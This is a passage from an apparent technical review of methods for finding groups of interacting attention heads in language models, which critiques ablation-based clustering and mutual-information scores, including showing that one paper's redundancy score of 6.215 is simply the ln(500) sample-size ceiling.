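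Despite this statistical signal, removing the best cluster improved the model's loss, and improved it more on texts outside the group than on texts within it. Xu concludes that the heads mainly add noise, and add less of it on texts in the group. The other measures are mixed. Within the group, the correct token's logit fell by 1.52, which counts as damage under Xu's own criteria. The cluster was also a weaker candidate than the others, with its 22 heads spread over eight layers and only two of them belonging to a known type. The result shows that a cluster can pass a careful statistical test without being a useful circuit, but one failed cluster in one model does not show that the approach fails for mixture-of-experts models in general.

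Xu also followed heads through training and found that attention patterns and function can develop separately. In two models, heads that attend to the first token became important about 2 billion tokens before their attention pattern formed. At one checkpoint, previous-token heads had a sharp pattern, but the removal test showed no sign that they mattered. A matrix of attention patterns could therefore miss heads that matter and group heads that do not.

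### Pair scores from information theory

Another approach treats the heads' outputs as random variables and measures how much one head's behaviour reveals about another's. For two heads, the mutual information is

$$I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X, Y),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a variable is. This is statistical dependence, which can differ greatly from a removal effect. Two heads that respond to the same word can have high mutual information even if neither affects the other and the model needs neither. Conversely, a backup head that always writes the same thing in the intact model has zero mutual information with the head it would replace, even if removing both would be disastrous. Mutual information is also symmetric and never negative, so it cannot give a direction or distinguish substitutes from heads that need each other.

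In *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, Bouchaffra (2026) computed these scores for pairs of heads within the first layer of GPT-2 and BERT, using 500 school maths problems. The data for each head were the positions of the tokens it attended to most. In BERT, almost every pair scored about 6.215, which Bouchaffra interprets as evidence of uniform redundancy.

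But 6.215 is the natural logarithm of 500, the highest score possible with 500 examples. Any two heads get this score if neither repeats a sequence of positions across problems, even if they have nothing else in common. So the score probably reflects the sample size rather than redundancy between the heads.

The same ceiling can explain the paper's evidence of redundancy among three heads, a score of −5.403 for heads 0, 1 and 2 of GPT-2. If heads 0 and 2 are at the ceiling, this score equals minus the entropy of head 1, whose lowest pair scores are about 5.4. Detecting real differences would require more examples or a coarser description of each head's attention.

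Bouchaffra also removed the 20% of GPT-2's heads with the lowest combined scores. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random removal. With fewer heads removed, random removal sometimes did better. Each combined score includes the head's own entropy and half of its pair scores, so the result does not show that the pair scores are useful.

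*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* instead records the size of each head's output at every generated token, then measures how well two heads' current values predict their next ones. It splits this predictive information into a shared part, which either head provides alone, and a joint part, which is available only from both together. Each head's score is the average joint part over all its pairs minus the average shared part.

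In Gemma3-12B-IT, removing the highest-scoring heads reduced accuracy the most, removing random heads reduced it less, and removing the lowest-scoring heads reduced it least. This is better evidence that the scores can identify important heads. But each score is an average over all of a head's pairs, which discards the information about which heads belong together, so the test does not validate any particular entry or group in the matrix.
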